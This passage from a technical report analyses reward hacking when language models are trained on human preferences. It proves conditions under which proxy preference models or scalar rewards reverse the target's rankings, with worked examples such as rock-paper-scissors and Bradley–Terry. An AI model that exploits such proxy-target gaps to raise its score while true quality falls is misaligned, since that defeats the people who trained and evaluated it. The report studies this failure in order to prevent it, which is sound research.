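| Equivalent | J₁ and J₂ put the policies in the same order | φ₁(p, q) and φ₂(p, q) are always both positive, both negative or both zero |
| Simplification | The proxy reverses no strict ranking, keeps every tie and adds at least one | The proxy reverses no strict comparison, keeps every tie and adds at least one |

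Unlike ties in expected return, ties under a preference need not be transitive. Policy *a* can tie with *b*, and *b* with *c*, while *a* beats *c*. A preference therefore need not sort policies into groups of equals, which matters for finite policy sets below.

### The proportional-margin theorem

For one prompt with finitely many possible responses, a policy is a list of probabilities, and M is a square table with M(y, y') in row y and column y'. The list Mq gives each response's average margin against policy q. Then φ(p, q) = p · Mq, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) notes that the values of such a function on pure outcomes determine it completely, so M determines φ.

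*Theorem (derived here). Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, and neither M₁ nor M₂ is trivial on it. If the two are unhackable on the set, then M₂ = cM₁ for some positive number c.*

1. *Small steps away from one policy.* Pick a policy q inside the open set. Every policy ties with itself, so q · M₁q = 0 and q · M₂q = 0. Now move from q to q + εd, where the entries of d add up to zero so that the probabilities still add up to 1. By linearity, the new policy's margins against q are ε(d · M₁q) and ε(d · M₂q). For small enough ε the new policy is still in the set. If the pair is unhackable, then, no such d makes the first product positive and the second negative. The same holds for any list v at all. Subtracting from v the right multiple of q leaves a list that adds up to zero, and the part subtracted contributes nothing to either product.

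2. *Agreement at that policy.* Suppose M₁q and M₂q are both nonzero and point in different directions. Scale them to length 1, call them g₁ and g₂, and take v = g₁ − g₂. As in the proof for rewards, v gives a positive product with the first and a negative one with the second, which step 1 rules out. So M₂q = c(q)M₁q for some positive c(q). The exceptions are policies with M₁q = 0 or M₂q = 0. Since neither table is all zeros, these fill only lower-dimensional slices of the open set, and some small ball of policies avoids them.

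3. *One factor for all policies.* Take two policies q and q' in the ball for which M₁q and M₁q' do not lie on one line, and let m be the policy halfway between them. By linearity, M₂m is the average of c(q)M₁q and c(q')M₁q'. It is also c(m) times the average of M₁q and M₁q'. Lists that do not lie on one line combine to a given total in only one way, so c(q) = c(m) = c(q'). If M₁q and M₁q' do lie on one line, compare each with a third policy in the ball whose list lies off it. Such a policy exists because a nonzero skew-symmetric table has rank at least two: if M₁(a, b) = k is not zero, the rows and columns for *a* and *b* contain the block with 0 and k above −k and 0, and the two columns of that block point in different directions.

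4. *From the ball to the whole table.* A ball of policies contains enough independent lists to fix a table completely. Since M₂q = cM₁q throughout the ball, M₂ = cM₁.

For rewards, agreement at one point was enough because the direction of steepest increase is the same everywhere. Under a preference, that direction depends on the opponent, since a change that helps against q may hurt against q'. Step 3 of the proof handles this dependence. The proof uses linearity but not transitivity, so the theorem holds whether or not the preferences are cyclic.

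As with rewards, non-trivial unhackable pairs are equivalent. The proxy's win rates can still be closer to 50 percent than the target's, provided that every margin from 50 percent shrinks by the same factor. If the target's win rates for two pairs of responses are 80 and 65 percent, a proxy with win rates of 60 and 55 percent is harmless for those pairs, because both of its margins are a third of the target's.

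The conclusion resembles the uniqueness of bilinear utility, but that result assumes the two relations are identical, whereas here their ties may differ. The closest published result is a 1987 theorem by Fishburn and William Gehrlein, which Brandl and Brandt use as a lemma. Suppose two relations of this kind are defined over all lotteries, and every tie of the first is also a tie of the second. Then the second must be identical to the first, its exact reverse, or indifferent between all lotteries. It follows that only the trivial simplification is possible for a single prompt. A simplification keeps every tie, so it must be one of these three, but an identical relation adds no tie and a reversed one is forbidden. The theorem derived here replaces the condition on ties with one on reversals, and it applies to much smaller sets than the set of all lotteries.

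### Where the theorem applies

Considering only good policies does not prevent hackability, for much the same reason as with rewards. The set of policies that no opponent beats by more than ε under the proxy contains an unbeaten policy with a little randomness mixed in, along with all that policy's close neighbours, so the theorem applies. It also applies to the set of policies within a fixed distance of a reference policy, if the reference policy gives every response some probability. Keeping a language model close to its starting point limits how large a reversal can get but does not make the proxy and target unhackable.

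The theorem does not cover real networks, because it requires the set of policies to contain an open set. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so the distributions it can produce form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all distributions, which contains no open set. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues has the same limitation. The idea of the first two steps still works for changes the weights can produce. If one of those changes raises one margin against the current policy and lowers the other, a reversal exists. But a network might be unable to produce the change that separates two margins.

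The argument extends to several prompts, where φ averages the margin over prompts. Each prompt's part of a policy ties with itself, so steps 1 and 2 apply to each prompt separately, and step 3 gives one factor c for all prompts. A single factor requires the proxy to be right about how much each prompt matters relative to the others, as well as about the responses to each.

In sequential problems, discounted visit counts can replace response probabilities, much as long-run frequencies do for Colaço Carr and colleagues. The lemma by Skalse and colleagues that an open set of policies produces an open set of visit counts then provides what step 1 requires. The conclusion becomes φ₂ = cφ₁ for all policies. The tables M₁ and M₂ need not be proportional, because the environment's transitions limit which visit counts are possible, and different tables can agree on all of those. Similarly, different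 reward functions can give every policy the same return.

The theorem requires averaging. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the expected result of a contest with a risk measure, so that a policy's score also depends on how much its results vary. The resulting comparison is no longer linear in the policy's probabilities, so the proof does not cover it.

### Scalar rewards against a preference target

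The theorem has a blunt consequence for the usual way of training on human feedback (derived here). *If the target's margin is not additive, every non-trivial scalar reward, maximized in expectation, is hackable against it on any policy set that contains an open set.*

The proof is short. Maximizing a reward r in expectation means comparing policies by φ₁(p, q) = J(p) − J(q), whose margin is r(y) − r(y'). If the pair were unhackable, the target's margin would be c times this, or cr(y) − cr(y'), which is additive. The target is not trivial, since a margin of zero everywhere is also additive.

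Additive targets are rare among all possible targets, so one chosen without additivity in mind will almost never be additive. For 100 responses, a margin consists of 4,950 separate numbers, one for each pair, while a reward has only 99, because adding a constant to every response's reward changes no comparison.

The Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two responses' scores r sets the odds between them, is the most familiar target that fails additivity. Suppose three responses have scores 0, 1 and 2. A gap of 1 gives the better response a win rate of 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Additivity would require 96 percent for the larger gap, because the two smaller margins over 50 percent, about 23 points each, would have to add up. A shortfall appears with any three distinct scores, because the margin equals half the hyperbolic tangent of half the gap, and this curve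 flattens as the gap grows. With a Bradley–Terry target read as a win rate, every non-trivial scalar reward, including the score r that generated the annotators' choices, is therefore hackable once there are three distinct reward levels. The example by Munos and colleagues, in which the policy with the lower mean score wins slightly more than half its contests, is an instance of this result.

With only two reward levels, the problem disappears because win rate and expected reward rank all policies the same way. For example, if every response is either right or wrong, and a right one beats a wrong one 80 percent of the time, the margin is 0.3 times the difference in correctness, which is additive.

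*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* describes reward hacking in the standard pipeline as the exploitation of gaps between a learned reward and true human preferences. If the target is a win rate, closing those gaps would not make the proxy and target unhackable, because even a perfectly recovered Bradley–Terry score is hackable against a win rate. This mismatch doesn't arise for designers who care about r itself and treat the annotators' choices as noisy evidence of it, because their target is the expected value of r.

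None of this requires cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) makes a similar distinction for competitive games. The Elo system gives each player one score and models the log-odds of one player beating another as proportional to the difference in their scores. The paper proves that Elo fails to extract the transitive part of some elementary games, even though those games are entirely transitive. The additivity in Elo applies to log-odds, whereas the theorem's applies to probabilities.

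How much a reversal matters depends on where it occurs. Under Bradley–Terry the two measures share a best policy, but Munos and colleagues also describe a population for which their best policies differ. It has three groups of nearly equal size. The first always prefers *y₂* to *y₁*, the second *y₁* to *y₃* and the third *y₃* to *y₂*, and each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, *y₁* gets the highest fitted Bradley–Terry reward, and maximizing that reward produces *y₁* every time, even though *y₂* beats *y₁* in nearly two thirds of contests. If the first group is slightly larger, maximizing the reward produces *y₂* instead, which loses to *y₃* about as often. The unbeaten policy gives each response a probability close to one third and shifts only slightly as the groups change size.

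### Correct labels are not enough

A general preference model takes two responses as input and estimates P directly, so it can represent targets that are not additive. Munos and colleagues mention as an advantage that optimizing preferences directly could avoid reward hacking. By the theorem, it avoids hacking in the strict sense only if the model gets the relative sizes of all the margins right, which requires more than picking the right winner in every pair.

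An example with three responses is enough to show this (derived here). Both the proxy and the target prefer *y₁* to *y₂*, *y₂* to *y₃*, and *y₁* to *y₃*, but by different amounts.

| Contest | Proxy margin | Target margin |
|---|---|---|
| *y₁* over *y₂* | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| *y₂* over *y₃* | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose one policy always gives *y₂* and another gives *y₁* or *y₃* with equal probability. Under the proxy, *y₂* has a margin of −0.1 against *y₁* and 0.4 against *y₃*, for an average of 0.15. Under the target, the margins are −0.4 and 0.1, for an average of −0.15. The first policy's win rate against the second is therefore 65 percent under the proxy and 35 percent under the target. The margin of *y₁* over *y₃* does not affect this comparison and can be the same under both. If it is 0.5, the margins are additive under both the proxy and the target, so the reversal requires neither cycles nor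 curvature.

The closest published definition applies to responses. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) studies how to find a learned evaluator's errors before a policy exploits them. It calls a prompt and two responses an ε-adversarial triplet if the average prediction of several preference models favours one response while the true preference favours the other, by a margin of more than ε. The threshold excludes near-ties, where a reversal hardly matters. A single adversarial triplet makes the pair of proxy and target hackable, because two policies can give the two responses to that prompt and tie on all other prompts by behaving identically. The converse is false, since the proxy in the table is hackable but has no adversarial triplet for any ε, including zero.

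The usual test of a reward or preference model is how often it picks the response that people preferred. A model could score perfectly on this test and still be hackable, because the test ignores the sizes of the predicted probabilities. A check on a preference model should therefore also compare its predicted probabilities with observed ones. Training takes more account of these sizes. Reward models are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, so if annotators favour a response nine times out of ten, a prediction of 60 percent fits their answers worse than one of 90 percent.

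The same failure can occur across prompts, even when each prompt has only two responses. Suppose half of all prompts concern programming and half medicine, and 70 percent of people prefer the better answer in both fields. The proxy puts this share at 70 percent for programming but 90 percent for medicine. Policy q always gives the better programming answer and the worse medical one. Policy p always gives the worse programming answer but gives the better medical one three times out of four. Under the target, p's margin against q is −0.2 on programming and 0.15 on medicine, for an average of −0.025. Under the proxy, the medical margin doubles to 0.3 and the average becomes 0.05. Training on this proxy can therefore reduce programming quality in exchange for smaller gains in medicine, even though the proxy ranks the better answer higher on every prompt.

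A uniform mistake about confidence can also make a pair hackable. For example, a Bradley–Terry target might have scores 0, 1 and 2, while a proxy with the same model has scores half as large. The proxy ranks the responses correctly and keeps the gaps between scores in proportion. Its margins for target gaps of 1 and 2 are about 0.12 and 0.23, against 0.23 and 0.38 for the target. The ratios are about 0.53 and 0.61, so no single factor c fits and the pair is hackable. On the log-odds scale the two would be exactly proportional, so whether this proxy is safe by the strict definition depends on the scale used to compare policies.

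Estimating the sizes accurately also takes a lot of data, which gives a scalar reward an advantage. Formenti and colleagues consider a case where the true margin is additive and annotators judge every pair of K responses n times. An unrestricted preference model estimates each pair's margin from that pair's n judgments alone, whereas a reward model can score each response by averaging its results against all the others, which uses far more judgments. Their formulas imply that with 100 closely matched responses, the reward model's typical error in a margin is about seven times smaller. They conclude that general preference models can be *more* prone to reward hacking when a scalar reward can describe the target correctly.

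The choice is therefore between two sources of error. A scalar reward cannot match a target that is not additive, however much data there is. A general preference model can match it in principle, but its many separate estimates will never be exactly proportional to the true values. Skalse and colleagues concluded from Theorem 1 that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and the same holds for learned preference models. Since neither is unhackable under the strict definition, it is more useful to compare how large their reversals are and how easily training finds them.

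### Finite policy sets

With finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies exist again. The simplest case is a single prompt and policies that each always give one fixed response. Each comparison between two of these policies is one entry of the table M. We can build a proxy by copying the target's table and changing one nonzero margin to zero in both directions. This reverses no comparison, so the new table is unhackable against the target, and the added tie makes it not equivalent to the target. It is non-trivial as long as another strict comparison remains. With only two responses, no strict comparison remains, and this case makes Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues false as worded.

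Preferences allow more of these simplifications than rewards do. If the target ranks *a* above *b* above *c*, a reward can tie *a* with *b* or *b* with *c* and keep the other rankings. It cannot tie only *a* with *c*, because *b* lies between them. A preference can tie any one or any two of the three pairs, so it has six non-trivial simplifications, while a reward has two.

In other finite sets, a single comparison cannot always change on its own, because φ links the comparisons of policies that are mixtures of others or that share visit counts in a sequential problem. The original proof still works with a path from M₂ to −M₂ that avoids trivial margins (derived here). Such a path exists if the policies' probabilities or visit counts do not all lie on one straight line, because φ then has at least three degrees of freedom on the set and the path can go around zero. If they all lie on a line,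 φ has only one degree of freedom and the construction fails, as it does for rewards.

Skalse and colleagues' test for simplifications begins by sorting the policies into groups with equal return. Ties under a preference need not form groups, so the test has to start differently here. The bilinear, skew-symmetric comparisons on the set that keep every tie of a non-trivial target form a linear space. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when this space has at least two dimensions (derived here), because the path to −M₂ can then stay inside the space and avoid zero. A one-dimensional space contains only multiples of the target.

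Like the corresponding reward proxies, these proxies stop being safe when policies become slightly random. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer *a* to *b*, 70 percent prefer *b* to *c*, and 80 percent prefer *a* to *c*, and the proxy matches these figures except that it ties *a* with *c*. Among the three policies that always give a single response, the proxy reverses none of the target's preferences. Now let policy p give *a* 97 percent of the time and *c* otherwise, and let q give *a* 98 percent of the time and *b* otherwise. Because of the tie, p beats q under the proxy with a win rate of about 50.4 percent, but it loses under the target with about 49.5 percent.

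## Turning pairwise preferences into a score for each policy

The head-to-head relation can be cyclic because it only compares two policies at a time. One way to avoid cycles is to compute a score for each policy from the preference function and rank policies by that score. The ranking is complete and transitive, and the definition of hackability by Skalse and colleagues applies with the score in place of expected return. Improvement paths can't return to where they started, so it again makes no difference whether paths or pairs of policies define hackability. But there are several ways to compute a score, and two scores from the same preference function can form a hackable pair.

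### Margin against a fixed opponent

The simplest score is a policy's margin against one chosen comparison policy, written μ:

φ(p, μ) = Σ p(y) r(y), where r(y) = Σ μ(y') M(y, y').

Here r(y) is the average margin of response y over the opponent's responses. The score is the expected value of r, which is an ordinary reward, so Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues applies unchanged. On a policy set that contains an open set, two non-trivial scores of this kind are unhackable only if one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

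The best-known example is identity preference optimization, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. It maximizes the win rate against μ, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They point out that this is standard training on human feedback with the win rate as the reward. In their version, μ is the policy that wrote the responses shown to annotators, while *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the reference policy as μ. Fixing the opponent also works in sequential problems. In the Markov decision contests of Colaço Carr and colleagues, it gives each state-action pair a reward equal to the pair's average margin over the moments of the opponent's long run.

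The ranking depends on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, where the winner of each contest always wins, the scores are as follows.

| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paper | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Switching from rock to paper raises the score against rock from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the score against scissors from 0.5 to −0.5. If the proxy scores policies against rock and the target scores them against scissors, the pair is hackable, even though both use the same preference function and neither contains an error.

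*If a margin is not additive, there are two responses that, used as opponents, give scores that are hackable with respect to each other on any policy set that contains an open set* (derived here). Suppose instead that no two responses give such scores. By Theorem 1, the rewards that responses give as opponents are then all multiples of a single non-trivial reward r plus constants, so M(y, a) = c(a) r(y) + d(a) for every response y and opponent a. Since a ties with itself, d(a) = −c(a) r(a), so M(y, a) = c(a)(r(y) − r(a)). Swapping y and a must flip the sign, so c(a) = c(y) whenever r(a) and r(y) differ. Because r is non-trivial, two responses with the same r both differ in r from some third response, so c is the same for all responses and the margin is additive.

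Bradley–Terry preferences therefore have the problem too, even without a cycle. In the earlier three-response example by Munos and colleagues, one policy always gives the middle-scoring response, and the other gives the lowest-scoring response two-thirds of the time and the highest-scoring response one-third of the time. The first policy does better against the lowest-scoring response, winning 66.7 percent of contests compared with 63.3 percent for the second. But the second does better against the highest-scoring response, winning 23.3 percent compared with 18.2 percent for the first.

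Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also consider averaging the log-odds of winning instead of the probability. Under Bradley–Terry, this again ranks policies by expected return, whoever the opponent is. They prefer the probability because a unanimous preference has infinite log-odds, so the optimal policy never gives the losing response, however large the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Unanimous preferences are common in small samples. If the true win rate is 80 percent, three annotators will all choose the better response about half the time. With win rates, the two responses' scores differ by at most 1/2 if μ gives each response half the time, so the penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference.

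A very good opponent can be useless for scoring policies. Every rock-paper-scissors policy ties with the equal mixture, so the score against that mixture is trivial. In the budget example with 100 delegates, the unbeaten mixture beats only proposal D, so the score against it ranks policies only by how rarely they propose D.

An equal mixture of all options is still a choice of opponent, and it makes the ranking depend on how the options are listed. If rock appears twice in the list, the mixture plays rock half the time, and paper scores 0.125, rock 0 and scissors −0.125. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this kind of sum over all options to define what they call the Copeland winner, and they compare training on a reward model to choosing that winner.

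A standard reward model also ranks responses against a fixed opponent, the policy μ that supplied its training data, even though nobody chose μ for that purpose. Munos and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of responses from μ correctly predicts each response's win rate against μ, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The predicted win rate rises with the fitted reward, so the reward ranks responses by their win rate against μ.

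*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) gives an example of a majority cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the data contain no comparisons between A and C, the fitted reward is highest for A. If the data instead contain no comparisons between A and B, it is highest for B and lowest for A. Two reward models fitted to the same population can therefore be hackable with respect to each other because the annotators saw different pairs.

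The choice of opponent also affects the scores of language models. Munos and colleagues trained several models to summarize text and judged them with a larger model, PaLM 2. Against the common starting model, a policy trained on a reward model won 99.0 percent of contests, and one trained towards the unbeaten policy won 98.2 percent. In direct contests, however, the second policy beat the first 59.8 percent of the time. The 0.8-point difference could be noise, but when every trained policy wins nearly all its contests against the starting model, their scores can differ only slightly.

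### Margin against the worst opponent

Instead of fixing the opponent, one can score each policy against whichever opponent does best against it:

W(p) = the minimum of φ(p, q) over all policies q.

A mixture of responses can't do better against p than the mixture's best response, so some opponent that gives only one response reaches the minimum. Since every policy ties with itself, W is never above 0, and W(p) = 0 exactly when p is unbeaten. Maximizing W therefore gives the unbeaten policy, or minimax winner. When the margin is additive, W(p) is J(p) minus the highest reward of any response, so ranking policies by W is the same as ranking them by expected return.

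The worst-case score is generally not linear. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock and always playing paper both score −0.5, but an equal mixture of the two scores −0.25, because its worst opponent, paper, ties with it half the time and beats it the other half. An expected reward would have to give the mixture −0.5. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows more generally that scalar rewards can't express most tasks with several objectives, and here the margin against each opponent acts as a separate objective.

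The proof of Theorem 1 uses linearity, so it does not apply directly. The conclusion nevertheless survives.

*Theorem (derived here). For one prompt, suppose that neither M₁ nor M₂ is zero everywhere. If their worst-case scores W₁ and W₂ are unhackable on the set of all policies, they rank all policies the same way.*

1. *No flat regions.* The function W is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave: a mixture of two policies scores at least the average of their scores. A concave function that is constant on an open set has its maximum there. The maximum of W is 0, so every policy in the open set is unbeaten and any two of them tie. An open set of policies contains enough independent lists of probabilities to fix the whole table M, so M would have to be zero everywhere.

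2. *No one-sided ties.* Suppose W₁ ranks q above p but W₂ ties them. Consider the policies whose W₁ lies strictly between W₁(p) and W₁(q). There are some, because W₁ changes continuously along the mixtures of p and q, and they form an open set. Since the pair is unhackable, each of them has a W₂ no lower than that of p and no higher than that of q. These two are equal, so W₂ is flat on an open set, which contradicts step 1. The same argument works with W₁ and W₂ exchanged. There are no strict reversals either, so the two rankings are identical.

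The proof also works for any convex set of policies that contains an open set. Step 2 needs only continuity and the absence of flat regions, so it covers a worst-case proxy with an ordinary reward as the target. It also covers the setting of Swamy and colleagues, which Theorem 1 leaves out. They compare whole trajectories of a fixed length, so a fixed opponent gives a reward for each trajectory instead of each state-action pair. The resulting score is a polynomial in the action probabilities, so it can't be constant on an open set unless it is constant everywhere.

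Two worst-case scores can have the same best policy and still be hackable. If we reverse every result in rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability remains the only unbeaten policy. A policy that plays rock 60 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 10 percent has a worst-case score of −0.25 under the ordinary rules and −0.15 under the reversed ones. Swapping its probabilities for rock and paper raises the first score to −0.15 and lowers the second to −0.25.

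The theorem requires the same ranking of policies but not proportional margins. In a region where response *a* is always the worst opponent under the proxy and *b* is always the worst opponent under the target, each score is a margin against one fixed opponent. By the scalar argument, the margins against *a* under M₁ must match the margins against *b* under M₂, up to a positive factor and a constant. Margins against a response that is never the worst opponent make no difference.

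For example, suppose 90 percent of people prefer *a* to *b*, 80 percent prefer *a* to *c*, and 60 percent prefer *b* to *c*. Response *a* is the worst opponent for every policy. A proxy that matches the first two figures but has 60 percent preferring *c* to *b* still gives every policy the correct worst-case score. Under the head-to-head definition, the same proxy is hackable because it prefers *c* to *b* and the target does not.

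This tolerance comes with a drawback: the score can contradict the majority's preference even when the margins are correct. Most people prefer *b* to *c*, but the worst-case score is −0.4 for *b* and −0.3 for *c*, so *c* ranks higher. The score measures how badly a policy can lose, which may be of little use for comparing two policies that are both far from the best.

The worst-case score doesn't require choosing an opponent, but it depends on which opponents are allowed. In the Bradley–Terry example above, the highest-scoring response is every policy's worst opponent, so the mixed policy, which wins 23.3 percent of contests against it, ranks above the steady one, which wins 18.2 percent. Munos and colleagues consider a restricted problem in which the lowest-scoring response must be twice as likely as the highest. If opponents must meet the same restriction, none of them can always give the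 highest-scoring response. The ranking then reverses, because the steady policy is unbeaten and scores 0, while the mixed policy loses narrowly to it and scores −1/198.

### An opponent who sees the response

Pásztor and colleagues let the opponent move second. A policy they call the Leader gives a response, and another called the Follower sees it before answering. This is a Stackelberg game, the economists' name for a contest in which one player commits first. If the Follower always chooses the answer that does best against the response it has seen, the Leader's score is

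S(p) = Σ p(y) r(y), where r(y) is the lowest margin of y over any response.

S(p) differs from the worst-case score W(p) only in the order of averaging and minimizing. The worst-case opponent must choose one answer to the whole policy, while the Follower can choose a different answer to each response. Because the Follower has more information, S(p) is never above W(p). The two scores are equal for policies that always give the same response.

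Because the Follower reacts to each response separately, S is linear and Theorem 1 applies again. Two non-trivial Stackelberg scores are unhackable on a set that contains an open set only if the responses' worst margins under one score equal a fixed positive multiple of those under the other, plus a fixed constant. When M is additive, a response's worst margin is its reward minus the highest reward, so S ranks policies by expected return.

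Pásztor and colleagues also allow a penalty that keeps the Follower close to a reference policy of its own. The Leader still has an ordinary reward, because the Follower's best answer to a response doesn't depend on how often the Leader gives it. If the Follower's reference policy ignores the Leader's response, the score approaches the one against a fixed opponent as the penalty gets heavier, and the Stackelberg score as it gets lighter.

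They illustrate the game with a population of three types, whose rankings are A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Suppose the types make up 40, 35 and 25 percent of the population. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A's worst win rate is 40 percent, against C; B's is 35 percent, against A; and C's is 25 percent, against B. These are also the shares of people who rank each response first, so in this example the Stackelberg score equals the share of first choices.

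The Leader's best policy is to always give A. The unbeaten policy gives A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent. It has a worst-case score of 0 and a Stackelberg score of −0.155, while always giving A scores −0.1 on both. Switching from A to the unbeaten policy therefore raises the worst-case score and lowers the Stackelberg score, with the population and margins unchanged.

If the three types are equally common, every response has the same worst margin, so the Stackelberg score is trivial. Trivial scores are unhackable with respect to anything, so even a proxy that ignores the whole cycle counts as unhackable under this definition.

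### Choosing among them

| | Head-to-head | Fixed opponent | Worst case | Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares every two policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear | In each policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent of a chosen opponent | Yes | No | Yes, given the set of opponents | Yes, given the set of responses |
| Matches expected return for additive margins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
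| Best policies are always unbeaten | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| What a non-trivial unhackable proxy must get right on the set of all policies | All margins, up to a factor | Margins against the opponent, up to a factor and a constant | The ranking of all policies | Each response's worst margin, up to a factor and a constant |

The Stackelberg score has the first five properties, but its best policy can lose to another. No linear score can avoid this in general (derived here). In rock-paper-scissors, only the equal mixture is unbeaten. A linear score can be highest at that mixture only if all three responses score the same, in which case each response is also a best-scoring policy, even though it loses to another. If we keep the scalar theory, the best-scoring policy may therefore be one that most people would vote to replace.

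A fixed opponent suits designers who want to improve on a particular system, such as the model they already deploy. A policy's score is positive exactly when it beats that system, and no other score measures this as directly. The score is less useful for comparing two policies that both beat the system, as the summarization results show.

The worst-case score makes most sense when there is no natural baseline and future competitors are unknown. It doesn't depend on which policy supplied the training data, as long as the preference model is accurate. Swamy and colleagues add that if two populations have the same minimax winner, it is also a minimax winner for the merged population. But the minimax winner doesn't solve one of the problems they use to motivate it, in which a population splits evenly between two responses and a small error in a reward model leads to a policy that always gives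 one of them. If the estimated preference is 51 to 49, the only unbeaten policy also gives the first response every time. The more balanced solutions that Munos and colleagues describe need a cycle of at least three responses.

The strongest argument for the Stackelberg score is that people can often reject a response and ask for another. If the three types are equally common, a user who samples independently from the unbeaten policy sees their favourite within three attempts 70 percent of the time. A Follower that answers each response with the one that beats it covers the whole cycle in three attempts, so the user always sees their favourite. The Leader also never needs to randomize, which helps where answers have to be consistent.

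In practice, the difference between the last two scores may be small. Pásztor and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on preferences that combined five rating criteria. For 57 percent of prompts, the preferences among 20 responses contained a cycle. Even so, the Leader beat a policy trained towards the unbeaten one only 50.3 percent of the time. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's answers 60.5 percent of the time, so most of the benefit came from the second attempt.

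The head-to-head relation remains the best choice when the question is whether people would accept a particular change of policy, because it compares the two policies directly, without a third as opponent. The earlier caution about mixing two kinds of comparison also applies to these scores. For example, Pásztor and colleagues chose the training settings for all their methods by win rate against the original Qwen model, which is a fixed-opponent score, although only some of the methods were designed to maximize anything like it.

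## When step-by-step improvement goes in a circle

A score removes cycles by ranking all policies, but someone has to choose the score. If we keep the head-to-head relation instead, a policy no longer has a true value that could go down. Whether "optimizing the proxy lowers true value" still means anything then depends on whether the claim is about two policies or a sequence of them.

By optimizing, Skalse and colleagues mean a search that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends towards higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches an optimum. They could define hackability by pairs of policies because, for rewards, pairs and sequences give the same answer. For preferences the answers can differ, so the two need separate names. The pair definition stays as before. A proxy and a target are *path-hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains an improvement path whose last policy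 is worse than its first under the target.

### Pairs and paths

A hackable pair is always path-hackable, since a single step is already a path. *If the proxy's strict preferences are transitive, the converse also holds* (derived here). The earlier proof for rewards still works. By transitivity, the last policy of an improvement path beats the first under the proxy, so if it loses to the first under the target, the two policies form a reversal. This proof needs no assumptions about the target, so the two definitions agree when designers train on a scalar reward, even if the target is a population with cyclic preferences.

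When the proxy is cyclic, the path and pair definitions of hackability can disagree completely. No preference is hackable against itself under the pair definition, but *a preference is path-hackable against itself exactly when it has a cycle among the policies considered* (derived here). In a path that shows such hackability, each policy beats the one before it and the first beats the last, which closes a cycle. Conversely, cutting any cycle at one point gives such a path.

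If the proxy has a tie, the definitions can give different results even when the proxy has no cycle. Suppose the target prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, and the proxy has the same preferences except that it ties *a* with *c*. Among policies that always give the same response, the proxy never reverses one of the target's preferences. But moving from *c* to *b* to *a* is an improvement under the proxy at each step, and it ends at *a* even though the target prefers *c* to *a*.

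### A path through rock, paper and scissors

Suppose the proxy and the target are the same preference, in which paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, each with probability 0.9. The following improvement path is this report's own example.

| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Win rate against the policy before | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.46 |
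| p₁ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.516 | 0.34 |
| p₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.612 | 0.22 |

Each policy beats the one before, yet p₂ wins only 47.2 percent of contests against p₀, so the proxy is path-hackable even though it is perfect. The win rate against the worst opponent also falls by more than half.

We can write each policy as a mixture of the uniform policy, which plays each move a third of the time, and one fixed move. Policy p₀ is 90 percent uniform and 10 percent rock, p₁ is 60 percent uniform and 40 percent paper, and p₂ is 30 percent uniform and 70 percent scissors. The uniform part ties on average with every policy, so only the fixed moves affect the margin. The margin of p₁ over p₀ is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016, and that of p₂ over p₁ is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.112. But p₂ loses to p₀ by 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.028, because rock beats scissors.

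Geometrically, the three pure moves are the corners of an equilateral triangle and the uniform policy u is its centre. Since u ties with everything, φ(p, q) depends only on the arrows from u to p and from u to q. A skew-symmetric bilinear function of two arrows in a plane is always a multiple of the area of the parallelogram they span, so

φ(p, q) = k · (distance of p from u) · (distance of q from u) · sin(angle from q to p),

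where k is a positive constant and angles run in the direction from rock to paper to scissors. Policy p therefore beats q exactly when a turn of less than half a circle in that direction leads from q to p. How far either policy is from the centre affects the size of the margin but not the winner.

Any policy other than u can therefore be reached from any other such policy in at most three preferred steps. A turn of less than half a circle takes one step, and a larger one takes two. Two policies in the same direction from the centre tie, so an improvement path between them has to go all the way round, which takes three steps. Three steps can thus lead from a policy very close to uniform to one that always plays rock. The uniform policy is the only unbeaten policy, but it also beats nothing, so no improvement path can enter or leave it.

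Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a contest of this form the disc game and use it to explain a weakness of self-play, in which each new agent trains to beat the current one. Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats the earlier ones. In the disc game, agents can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, without getting stronger overall. In experiments on Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited resources in which cycles are common, training each new agent against an unbeaten mixture of the earlier ones worked far better than self-play.

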